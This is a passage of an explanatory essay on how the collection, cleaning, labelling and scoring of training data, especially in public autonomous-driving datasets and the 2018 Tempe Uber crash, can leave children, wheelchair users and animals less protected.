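# How training data and data collection carry moral assumptions about whose lives count

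## In what sense can data hold a moral assumption?

In machine learning, programmers make software by supplying examples, called training data, and a procedure for finding patterns in them, instead of writing every rule by hand. The resulting software helps decide when a car brakes, which patients get extra care and whom an army marks as a target. People decide what goes into the training data and how to describe it, and a body of work in computer science and philosophy holds that these decisions can make a system protect some people better than others, even when nobody intends it.

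Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, describes a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and gets about the city by pushing his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He goes faster than most pedestrians, craning his neck to see behind him, and his path can look erratic. At crossings, well-meaning strangers grab the chair and push him back to the pavement. Treviranus expected automated cars to misinterpret his movements too. A later briefing from the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF 2022), an American advocacy group, reports that a researcher gave a driving model images of a woman who also travels backwards in her wheelchair. According to the briefing, the model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should carry on through the intersection, into her. DREDF calls the evidence anecdotal, and one test of one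 unnamed model cannot show how often this happens. Presumably nobody wrote a rule telling the model to disregard her, and the failure arose in some other way when the model was made.

### How a learned system is made

Making a dataset starts with collecting material, for example by driving cars fitted with cameras or pulling files from a hospital's archive. The choice of city, hour and season determines who appears in the data. A fleet that drives through suburbs on dry afternoons will record few people pushing carts along unlit roads, and a hospital's archive has no files on patients who never reach the hospital.

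Developers then select which recordings to keep, discarding those that look broken, repetitive or odd. This step worries Treviranus most. "Cleaning" removes outlying data as noise so that the dominant patterns stand out. People with disabilities differ from the norm by definition, so a filter meant to remove errors can remove them too. It could remove Adam, for example, because his path across a junction is hard to tell from a tracking fault.

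Then people attach labels. A label is the answer the system learns to reproduce for an example, such as a box around a figure with the word "pedestrian", or a note that a patient recovered. Labellers of street scenes usually work from a class list, a fixed set of categories such as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. Anyone who fits none of the categories is put in the wrong one or left unmarked. (In 2018, a test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software made no allowance for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.) Often what matters is not recorded, so developers use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it, as when a health system predicts what patients will cost in order to find out who is ill.

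Sometimes no true label exists. If doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient after a cardiac arrest, nobody will ever learn whether that patient would have woken. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines what happens when developers fill such gaps in different, equally justifiable ways. The resulting models performed about equally well on patients whose outcomes were known, but their predictions differed drastically for patients whose outcomes were unknowable. A developer who checked only the known cases would have no reason to prefer one model, and would be choosing among different prognoses for the other patients without noticing.

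Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to make its outputs match the labels, usually by minimizing the error averaged over all examples. Each example counts equally in that average, so a group with few examples has little effect on the result. Developers can give extra weight to rare cases or grave mistakes, so keeping the weights equal is also a decision.

Developers test a detector on examples they held back from training. An important measure is the miss rate, the share of people present whom the detector fails to find. Suppose a test set shows 990 people on foot and 10 in wheelchairs, and the detector misses 10 walkers and 5 wheelchair users. The overall miss rate is 1.5 percent, but the rate for wheelchair users is 50 percent. Developers see the second figure only if they test by group, reporting errors separately for each one.

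Wrong conclusions from a test can also harm people. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out. The scores suggested that such outcomes are only weakly predictable. If that conclusion is wrong, governments that accept it may pass up more effective and consistent policies. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, they may misallocate public money and harm the people it was meant to help. The paper accepts that these outcomes are only weakly predictable, and expects models to have low average accuracy and to do consistently badly for large subgroups.

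Last, someone sets a decision threshold. A detector typically estimates the probability that a person is ahead, and the system acts, for example by braking, when that probability exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold means the car misses fewer people but makes more needless stops, which irritate passengers and can cause rear-end collisions. For a given detector, changing the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error. One can work out what ratio of harm between a missed person and a needless stop would justify the chosen threshold.

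Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that the ethics of automated cars lies in choices of this sort and hardly at all in the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The puzzle supposes a single choice with certain results, whereas a car makes a long sequence of decisions from partial observations. At each decision, the car's software compares probable futures using a reward that engineers define. Values enter through that reward and through how engineers settle conflicts between objectives, such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable.

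Values can also enter a system through preference data, not just through what the system can perceive or predict. Preference data are recorded human choices between outcomes, used to teach or justify a system's priorities. Researchers can collect them by asking people directly whom a car should spare or which patient should get a kidney. The moral content is explicit, which makes it easier to dispute than in perceptual data, which can carry values without anyone having mentioned morality. Roff objects that a model of people's answers describes what those people think, which may be far from what morality requires.

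### Valuing people less, or seeing them less well

An unequal result does not by itself show that people were valued unequally. Someone may have intended to value them unequally, as when a hospital openly puts children first in the queue. Or the system may have an implicit valuation, meaning that it works as if some people's interests had been given more weight than others', whether or not anyone chose those weights. Or some cases may just be harder. A detector will miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at night more often than one in a yellow jacket at noon, even if its makers care about both equally.

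Economists have a way of separating how much a policy values people from how much those people stand to gain. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, start from a policy that ranks households for some benefit. In the simplest form of their model, household A goes ahead of household B when

μ(A) × Δv(A) > μ(B) × Δv(B),

where Δv is what a household gains from the benefit and μ is the weight that the policy places on its welfare. The ranking is observable and an experiment can yield estimates of the gains, so the analyst can solve for the weights. A programme that serves the poor first turns out to be compatible with three different valuations. It may weight the poor more heavily, if everyone gains the same. It may weight everyone equally, if the poor gain more. If the poor gain very much more, it may even weight the rich more heavily.

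They applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. Indigenous households were more likely than others to receive the money, but they also gained so much more from it that the ranking was consistent with weighting them 11.7 percent lower than non-indigenous households. An otherwise similar indigenous household had to stand to gain about 13 percent more (1 ÷ 0.883) to get the same rank, counting a fixed value for receiving the programme at all as part of the gain. These weights fit the ranking, but officials may not have intended them. The weights also depend on which variables the analyst includes in the model. If officials favour one race and the analyst leaves race out, the bias can look like a preference about income.

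Likewise, if a detector misses people in one group more often, that is a reason to check whether those people were valued less. Showing that they were also requires knowing how hard they were to detect and what it would have taken to do better.

Difficulty, though, depends partly on earlier choices. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap in error between groups into bias, variance and noise. Bias, in the statistical sense, comes from a model too simple to fit the pattern. Variance comes from having too few examples, so that a different sample would have produced a noticeably different model. Noise is the uncertainty that remains given what was measured. In case studies on income, mortality and review ratings, they found that collecting more data often narrowed the gap without reducing accuracy, and they recommend it over constraining the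 model when the problem is small samples or unmeasured variables. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that noise, which textbooks call irreducible, belongs to the data collection pipeline and not to the learning process, so it is irreducible only for someone who can't change how the data are collected. The pedestrian in the dark coat is hard to detect with an ordinary camera but may be easy to detect with a heat sensor.

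A difference in difficulty can turn into an implicit valuation when developers know of an affordable remedy and don't use it. Their system then works as if the safety of the people it misses were worth less than the price of the remedy. People will reasonably differ on how affordable and how well known the remedy must be, and I see no sharp line.

### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. The classic argument about it comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want a great deal of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient,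 but we settle for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis involves this kind of judgment whether or not scientists notice themselves making it, and thought that people who make it haphazardly leave part of their method uncontrolled.

A decision threshold is a numerical version of Rudner's "strong enough", applied to the hypothesis "there is a person ahead". This concerns action, but the question here is about data. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extends the argument to an earlier stage, when scientists describe their evidence.

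Douglas's main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of liver tissue from the study's female rats at least three times, and their tumour counts differed. The first evaluation was for the original study, the second was for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and the third was at the request of the paper industry in 1990. In the last round, seven pathologists using new standards intended to add clarity still disagreed and resorted to majority votes. Their count led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will produce few false alarms but understate the danger to the public. Calling them all malignant will protect the public more fully but may burden industry needlessly. More data would reduce both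 kinds of error, but a single two-year study of 200 rats costs roughly $3 million, according to Douglas.

Douglas also considers an obvious remedy, hiding from the pathologists which dose each rat had received. If doubtful cases are spread evenly across the groups, a consistent bias in judging them does little harm to the comparison. But in this study the borderline growths clustered at the higher doses, where other liver damage revealed the dose anyway.

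A labeller is in much the same position when deciding whether a dark smudge at the roadside is a person or a bin. An instruction to skip doubtful figures is less neutral than it looks, because those figures are not a random sample of everyone on the street. They are more likely to be people who are far off, half hidden or unusual in outline. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) connects inductive risk with judgments about whether training data are sufficient, and with practical decisions about their size and inclusiveness, though it concedes that applying the argument to algorithms takes "a stretch of the imagination". The argument seems to apply fairly easily to a label, which asserts something that can be false. Applying it to the decision to film in one city and not another is harder, because that decision asserts nothing until someone treats the footage as a fair sample of the world.

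Rudner and Douglas show that somebody's values have to settle such matters. Finding out whose values, and which ones, requires studying actual datasets. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) propose to write the history of the datasets on which researchers train and compare models, asking who made them, under what conditions, and what and whose values shaped the choice of data to collect. Similar research on computer vision has found that dataset makers value efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over acknowledging their own standpoint, and work on models over work on data. Valuing efficiency could plausibly lead to skipping the doubtful smudge. But this evidence is about what makers write about their datasets, so we can't use it to estimate how many more pedestrians a car will miss as a result.

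### Are data only facts?

A sceptic may accept all this about decisions but deny it about data. On this view, a photograph of a street records what stood in front of the lens, and values enter later, when someone sets a threshold or puts the car on the road. Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin made the same objection to Rudner, arguing that weighing the consequences of error is not part of the scientist's job. On a common version of this view, scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the rest to those who use the result.

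Rudner answered that reporting a probability of, say, 0.8 already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8. But a person can state an estimate, and how uncertain it is, without treating it as settled. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion on pragmatic grounds, based on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results to policy makers.

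Douglas has the better reply when it comes to data. Scientists risk error well before anyone accepts a theory, and the people who act on the result never hear about those risks. A regulator who sees only how many rats had tumours cannot weigh the borderline slides, because the count doesn't show which slides were borderline. An engineer who sets a braking threshold has a similar problem. She can require caution when the model reports a 30 percent chance of a person, but if the model was trained on labels that don't count people moving backwards in wheelchairs as people, it may report a chance close to zero, and no reasonable threshold will help.

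The sceptic is still right about a good deal. Douglas agrees that once the evidence and the background assumptions are fixed, values don't affect whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. Wanting a street to be empty isn't evidence that it is. Footage that nobody uses endangers nobody, and the same footage may be adequate for counting lorries but useless for protecting pedestrians. Any moral assumption therefore belongs to the data together with a use. Some of the judgment can also be left until later. The seven pathologists could have reported their split votes instead of a verdict, and a dataset can keep the disagreements among its labellers so that whoever sets the threshold can take them into account. But this works only for doubts that someone recorded. If a filter has deleted Adam's path as a tracking fault, or no camera ever passed his street, the dataset contains no disagreement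 to consider.

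## Who is left out when driving data are collected and labelled?

Companies that run automated cars keep most of their training data to themselves. Academic researchers therefore rely on public driving datasets, which are collections of street recordings in which labellers have drawn boxes around road users. The published documentation for four well-known datasets, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset, BDD100K and CityPersons, is detailed enough for outsiders to follow a recording from the street to the test score. People can be left out at any step, including the scoring.

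### Where and when the cars film

nuScenes grew out of a taxi business. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, describe how the company nuTonomy began a robotaxi pilot in Singapore in 2016 and later used the same vehicles to record the dataset. The cars filmed in a few districts of Singapore and Boston, cities that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, describe as known for dense traffic and difficult driving. Waymo, another robotaxi company, filmed with its own fleet in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, calculate that the Waymo recordings cover 76 square kilometres, against 5 for nuScenes.

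For *BDD100K*, tens of thousands of drivers uploaded clips from their own journeys, mostly in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018). CityPersons adds new labels to an older dataset, Cityscapes, whose makers drove through the centres of large cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. A robotaxi firm films where it hopes to carry passengers and drivers film wherever they are going, and neither is trying to collect a fair sample of pedestrians.

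| Dataset | Filmed in | Filmed at night | Classes for people | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 11.6% of labelled frames | adult, child, construction worker, police officer, wheelchair, stroller, personal mobility device | labelled but not scored |
| Waymo Open Dataset | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | about 10% of scenes | pedestrian, cyclist | no boxes, but classes in a separate set of image labels |
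| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco Bay Area, other US regions | about half of videos | pedestrian, rider | no class |
| CityPersons | 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries | none | pedestrian, rider, sitting person, other person | no class |

The hour of filming affects what a model learns, though less than one might expect. Yu and colleagues trained the same detector on three sets of 30,000 images and scored it by average precision, which rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. The detector trained on daytime images scored 30.6 out of 100 by day and 23.6 at other hours. Training on a random mixture of hours halved that gap, to 29.5 and 26.0. Training only on images from outside daytime did not help further: the score at those hours was 25.3. So filming at night recovers part of the loss, and the rest seems to come from darkness itself, at least with an ordinary camera.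 (These scores average over all ten classes, traffic lights included, so they say little about pedestrians in particular.)

All four datasets are small by industrial standards. *STELLAR* (2026) trained models on more than 50 million driving examples. A gap in a public dataset therefore does not prove that a commercial car has the same gap. But other dataset makers have copied the nuScenes format, and researchers use scores on these benchmarks to choose between designs. Collecting more data also does not help a person whom the class list or the scoring rule leaves out.

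### Which frames and people the makers keep

Selection can add unusual people to a dataset as well as remove them. The nuScenes team picked its 1,000 scenes by hand, each 20 seconds long, and looked for "interesting" ones with jaywalkers, animals, ambulances or construction sites. For nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 still images, the team chose about three quarters of the images because a detector was uncertain about them, with extra attention to rare classes and bad weather, and sampled the rest uniformly. This is a sensible way to find hard cases, but it can miss images where someone is on the road and the detector is confident that the road is empty. The uniform sample offers some protection against that.

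The team also removed around 50 images for privacy, because pedestrians stood so close to the camera that viewers might recognise them. The number is tiny, but the dataset lost examples of the people a car most needs to detect.

nuTonomy outsourced the labelling to a company, Scale AI, whose quality checks Fong and colleagues call undocumented. Their own team then reviewed the results and found several missing labels. One of the labelling rules discards any box that contains no returns from radar or lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The makers reason that such objects are probably distant or hidden. However, Caesar and colleagues note that cars return more lidar points than pedestrians do, being larger and more reflective. At the same distance, then, the rule is more likely to delete a person than a car, even if a camera saw both clearly.

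In the CityPersons dataset, labellers mark "ignore regions" where they cannot tell whether someone is present or cannot separate the individuals in a crowd. They mark posters, statues, mannequins and reflections the same way. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) counted about 13,000 ignore regions and 35,000 labelled people in *CityPersons*. They had good reason to exclude these regions from training, because treating an indistinct crowd as empty background teaches a detector something false. On an earlier benchmark, their detector improved by 1.3 percentage points when training avoided such regions.

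A stronger exclusion comes when detectors are scored. Researchers who study pedestrian detection usually report results on the "reasonable" subset, a convention CityPersons adopted from the earlier Caltech benchmark. A pedestrian counts only if the figure is at least 50 pixels tall in the image and no more than 35 percent hidden. Finding or missing anyone else does not change the detector's score. Zhang and colleagues also trained their baseline detectors only on the reasonable pedestrians. When they sorted the pedestrians in CityPersons by which parts of the body were hidden, 56 percent fell into patterns that roughly match the reasonable subset. Partial hiding would thus exclude about 44 percent, even before the height rule.

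The height rule treats short people differently, although it mentions only pixels. A figure's height in the image is roughly

h = f × H / d,

where H is the person's real height, d the distance and f a constant of the camera. With h set at 50 pixels, a person counts out to a distance of f × H / 50, which is proportional to height. A child of 90 centimetres drops out of the score at half the distance of an adult of 1.8 metres. Parked cars also hide more of the child.

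The rule has a fair defence, though it is stronger for small figures than for hidden ones. Labellers often disagree about tiny or mostly hidden figures, so a benchmark that included them would partly score detectors against guesses. Zhang and colleagues also allow researchers to report results on other subsets. Someone far off will grow in the image as the car approaches. But someone about to step out from behind a van may be only a few metres away, and by the time enough of that person is visible to count as "reasonable", the car may have no room to stop.

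Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, added labels for age, sex, skin tone and means of transport to more than 90,000 people in six datasets, including BDD100K, CityPersons and nuImages. On average, only 1 percent of them were children under 14, and over 90 percent were adults. Children make up a far larger share of the population in all the countries where the data were collected, though perhaps not of the people in a city centre during school hours. The study may also undercount children, because it left out people whose bounding boxes were too small to judge, and a child half as tall as an adult fills about a quarter of the area at the same distance.

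The age labels are shakier than they look, too. Five annotators labelled a shared sample, and their average agreement on age was 94.7 percent. But when nearly everyone is an adult, chance alone would produce agreement of 90.9 percent. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of reliability, corrects for this:

(94.7 − 90.9) / (100 − 90.9) ≈ 0.42.

The annotators achieved 42 percent of the possible improvement over chance, compared with 84 percent for means of transport. A developer who wanted to test a detector on children would have few examples, some of them doubtful.

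### Class lists and the crash in Tempe

Class lists vary a great deal, from four categories in the Waymo Open Dataset (vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs) to 23 in nuScenes. Any list produces borderline cases, such as a person pushing a bicycle. Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, settle that one explicitly. Their class "person" covers people who would mainly rely on their legs to move, and the definition mentions people pushing a bicycle. Scale AI's instructions offer a label for a "Pedestrian with Object", which covers people pushing bicycles, carts or strollers. (A baby in someone's arms counts as the object, which sounds worse than it is, since a car that avoids the adult avoids the baby.)

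Elaine Herzberg, 49, was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated test car. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software struck her at 39 miles per hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains what the software did.

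The software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It then predicted where the object would go, using the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was to travel along its lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as a new object.

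| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
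| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's way |

The car detected Herzberg in time, but for more than four seconds its software predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. She was walking steadily towards that path, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence of her movement. When it finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. After that second, the braking Uber permitted could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard to soften one. Instead, the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown.

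According to the NTSB, the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software had a pedestrian class, but the design tied it to where pedestrians were expected to be and how they were expected to move. Too few training examples of people pushing bicycles at night may also have contributed, but the car's records aren't enough to establish that.

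Discarding the earlier positions, delaying the braking and limiting its force were all engineering decisions. Uber's software also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Its own system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object is reclassified. Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

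Supervision also failed, and the NTSB gave this the most weight. It named the inattention of the human operator as the probable cause. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier.

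The class list therefore did not kill Herzberg, but the assumption about where pedestrians cross left her, in effect, with only the operator to protect her. Someone on a crosswalk would also have been protected by the software's predictions.

### Wheelchair users

Uber's software predicted that a bicycle would travel along its lane. A similar assumption may explain why driving models failed the woman who moves backwards in her wheelchair. Treviranus has recounted showing footage of her to several models, all of which drove on. The developers replied that the models had not yet been trained on enough examples of people in wheelchairs, and added more. By Treviranus's account, the retrained models then ran the woman over with greater confidence. Treviranus presumed that they had learned from the average wheelchair to predict movement in the direction it faces. The evidence is anecdotal, but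 it is plausible that more data on typical wheelchair users can make a model more confident in a wrong prediction about an untypical one.

Even typical wheelchair users are scarce in the public data. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found that users of wheelchairs and personal mobility devices, such as electric scooters, made up less than 1 percent of people across the datasets. That may not be far below wheelchair users' share of the population, so the small absolute number of examples is at least as much of a problem as their low share.

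nuScenes is the only one of the four datasets with a wheelchair class. It has 503 wheelchair boxes, compared with 208,240 for adults. Since the labellers drew boxes twice a second, one person who stays in view for a whole scene accounts for about 40 of them. All 503 could come from as few as 13 people.

The official nuScenes benchmark ignores wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices, although the dataset labels them. Caesar and colleagues explain that they merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 labels, which left ten. Children (2,066 boxes) and police officers (727) fall well short of 10,000, but the benchmark includes them because they were merged with adults into the "pedestrian" class. Wheelchairs, strollers (1,072) and personal mobility devices (395) were not. Scarcity alone does not explain the difference, since strollers outnumbered police officers.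 They judged that a police officer is similar enough to a pedestrian and that a person in a wheelchair is not, perhaps thinking only of the shape of the boxes.

As a result, a detector can miss every wheelchair user in nuScenes and still get a perfect score. It may also lose points for reporting one as a pedestrian, because the scoring rules make an exception for bicycles in racks but not for people in wheelchairs.

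Cityscapes places wheelchair users in the class "rider", for people who rely on a device to move, along with cyclists, skaters and people on horses. It places babies in "person", the class for people who rely on their legs. CityPersons sorts people again by posture, so a wheelchair user might be labelled a rider, a sitting person or an "other person". The main score excludes all three classes, so the choice does not affect it. Newer class lists can have the same problem. *Mixed Signals* (2025) defines pedestrians as "individuals traveling on foot" and has a separate class for small mobility vehicles such as hoverboards and electric scooters. A labeller might put a powered wheelchair in the second class, but a manual one fits neither description well.

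It can make sense to label wheelchair users separately from people on foot. The two groups look and move differently, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect the means of transport to affect both detection and the prediction of movement. A separate class also allows testing by group, which BDD100K and the Waymo Open Dataset do not allow without new labels. But separation becomes dangerous when a rule then deletes small classes. A benchmark could instead score wheelchair users together with all other pedestrians and keep a tag that marks them as wheelchair users. The nuScenes labels already permit this, although an error rate based on perhaps 13 people would be very uncertain.

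None of the four has a class for any other disability, such as one for people with a white cane or a walking frame, and a camera generally can't show that a pedestrian is deaf. Yet software that predicts whether people will stop for a car relies on their seeing or hearing it. Labelling a blind man "pedestrian" is correct, but it omits his blindness, which is the most important fact about him for deciding how the car should respond.

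### Animals

Of the four datasets, only nuScenes has boxes around animals. It has 787 of them, but its benchmark drops the animal class, along with wheelchairs. Cityscapes puts animals in a leftover category of movable things, with rubbish bins, luggage, chairs and tables, and its challenges don't score that category. Waymo's 23 classes for labelling individual lidar points separate tree trunks from other vegetation but include no class for animals. Its classes for dividing up camera images do include birds and ground animals.

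In October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District and was well known in the neighbourhood. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away. The public lists don't show how Waymo's cars classify animals in service, so they can't show whether the lack of animal boxes contributed to the death. If the cat was under the car, a class called "cat" would have helped only if a sensor covered that area or the software kept track of an animal that had gone under and not come out.

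Hagendorff, Bossert, Tse and Singer argued in 2022 that researchers studying fairness in AI look for discrimination against people but overlook discrimination against animals. They also argued that training data contain speciesist patterns, which discount a being's interests because of its species, and that systems trained on such data reproduce and entrench these patterns. Street datasets give their argument some support. For example, labellers who follow the Cityscapes rules give a dog the same label as a suitcase, although the dog can suffer and may run.

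One reply is that a class list is a tool for avoiding killing people. A car can steer around a solid object without classifying it. Sudden braking for a squirrel might also injure a passenger or the driver behind, so a carmaker could leave out small animals to protect people, without holding any view about what squirrels are worth. The braking system Volvo had fitted to the car in Tempe could detect large animals. A collision with a moose can kill the people in the car, which is probably reason enough to include them.

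This reply explains the lists well, but it also supports part of the charge, because if animals enter the data only when they endanger people, their own interests have played no part in the choice. Most people would accept that a car should put a child before a cat, but far fewer would say that it should give the cat no weight when the road behind is empty and braking would add a few seconds to the trip. Software can give the cat some weight only if it can tell a cat from a plastic bag, and a dataset that puts animals and luggage in one class gives it no examples to learn from.

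## How do a group's numbers in the data affect how often the system fails it?

Even when a dataset includes a group and labels it correctly, a system may fail that group more often because it had few examples to learn from. If R_g is the error rate for group g and p_g is that group's share of the examples, the average error that training usually minimizes is

R = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + …,

with one term for each group. A group that makes up 3 percent of the examples therefore has 3 percent of the weight in the figure that training reduces.

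Test counts from Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, show what this means for pedestrians. Their images contain 20,115 people with age labels, of whom 591 (2.9 percent) are children. Across eight detectors, the average miss rate was 43.89 percent for children and 23.75 percent for adults, so

R = 0.029 × 43.89 + 0.971 × 23.75 ≈ 24.3 percent.

Halving the children's miss rate would lower R by about 0.64 points. Lowering the adults' rate by 0.66 points, from 23.75 to 23.09 percent, would lower R just as much. Either change means finding about 130 more people, but 130 is half of the missed children and only about one in 36 of the missed adults. If the small improvement for adults is easier to get, a procedure that minimizes the average will tend to get that one first. (These are test counts, and detectors train on a smoother measure of error than misses, but the same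 arithmetic applies to any training set with these shares.)

A group's share of the data matters most when a model can serve one group better only by serving another worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give a toy case in which a model must offer everyone the same number. The right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and the penalty is the squared distance from the right answer. If the groups are the same size, answering 0 gives the lowest average penalty. If the first group made up 97 percent of the data, the lowest average would come from answering −0.94. The first group's penalty would then be 0.0036 and the second group's 3.76, about a thousand times as large.

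Hashimoto and colleagues also show that such a gap can grow. They simulated two groups that began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, and let users quit in proportion to the errors they experienced. Chance differences made one group slightly smaller, so the retrained model served it slightly worse and more of its members left. After 500 rounds, the data contained almost nobody from that group. This could happen to a speech recogniser trained on data from its own customers. It is less of a worry with pedestrian detection, because pedestrians can't quit the system when it fails them.

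### How far more examples help

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a scaling law for the error in each group:

R_g ≈ a / n_g^p + b / n^q + d.

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total across all groups. The other quantities are constants to estimate from experiments, and a, b and d can differ between groups. The first term covers what a model can learn only from the group itself, and the second covers what it can learn from any group. For example, a detector could learn what coats and legs look like from images of adults, but might need images of children to learn a child's proportions. The last term, d, is a floor that more examples cannot lower.

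The exponent p determines how much the first term shrinks as a group's examples increase. Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets, allowing the exponents to differ between groups. In one task, a model classified small pictures by whether their subject travels by air or by land. For pictures of animals, p was 0.47, so doubling their number would cut the first term by 28 percent. In a task about skin lesions, p was 0.20 for patients aged 55 and over, so doubling their images would cut the term by only 13 percent.

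Rolf and colleagues show that a developer who cares only about average error should still collect more data from small groups than their share of the population, if the groups have the same constants and the total number of examples is fixed. A model learns more from the first few hundred examples of a rare group than from the same number added to a large one. With p equal to 1, each group should appear in proportion to the square root of its population share. A group that makes up 2.9 percent of the population should then supply about 15 percent of the data, or about 9 percent if p is 0.5. The developer doesn't have to value children more than adults to collect data this way. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) makes this point by separating the weight a planner puts on a group's errors from the amount of information available about the group.

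However, the law is too rough to determine how much data to collect from each group. Rolf and colleagues tried using it to plan a dataset of book reviews, fitting it separately to each of ten small pilot samples. For a dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82 percent, depending on the pilot. More data can also make a model worse, which the law does not account for. Of the 16,965 skin images, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised the model's score on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

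Some groups gain nothing from extra examples of their own. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models and trained them further on data in which a group's share ranged from none to all of the examples. A model for reading chest X-rays did equally well on old patients whether or not this further training included any. A model for skin lesions was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted how much the group would benefit. The distance between the two groups in the model's internal representation was a better predictor. If the model already represents old and young lungs in much the same way, it can be trained on examples of either. A low count is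 therefore a reason to test the system on that group, but it doesn't establish that the group is worse off.

Chen and colleagues split error into bias, variance and noise. More examples mainly reduce variance, which makes up most of the part of the error that shrinks in the scaling law. The floor is the error that remains however much data the model gets, and it consists of noise and any remaining bias. Data collectors can reduce the noise too, but only by recording more about each person rather than adding more people.

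Chen and colleagues found both kinds of problem in census data on income. They measured how often a model wrongly classed high earners as low earners. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap between men's and women's error rates by 40 percent, but the fitted curves suggested that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. The gap was especially wide among executives and managers, with error rates of 41 percent for women and 16 percent for men. The recorded facts may predict pay better for male managers than for female managers, in which case more detailed job categories might help.

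Chen and colleagues' study of deaths in intensive care shows that a group's error rate cannot be inferred from its share of the data alone. White patients made up 71 percent of the data, but Hispanic patients, at 3.4 percent, had the lowest error rate. The highest was among patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other", who made up 15 percent. The remedies Chen and colleagues propose do not correct faulty labels, a problem they set aside.

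### When should the car brake?

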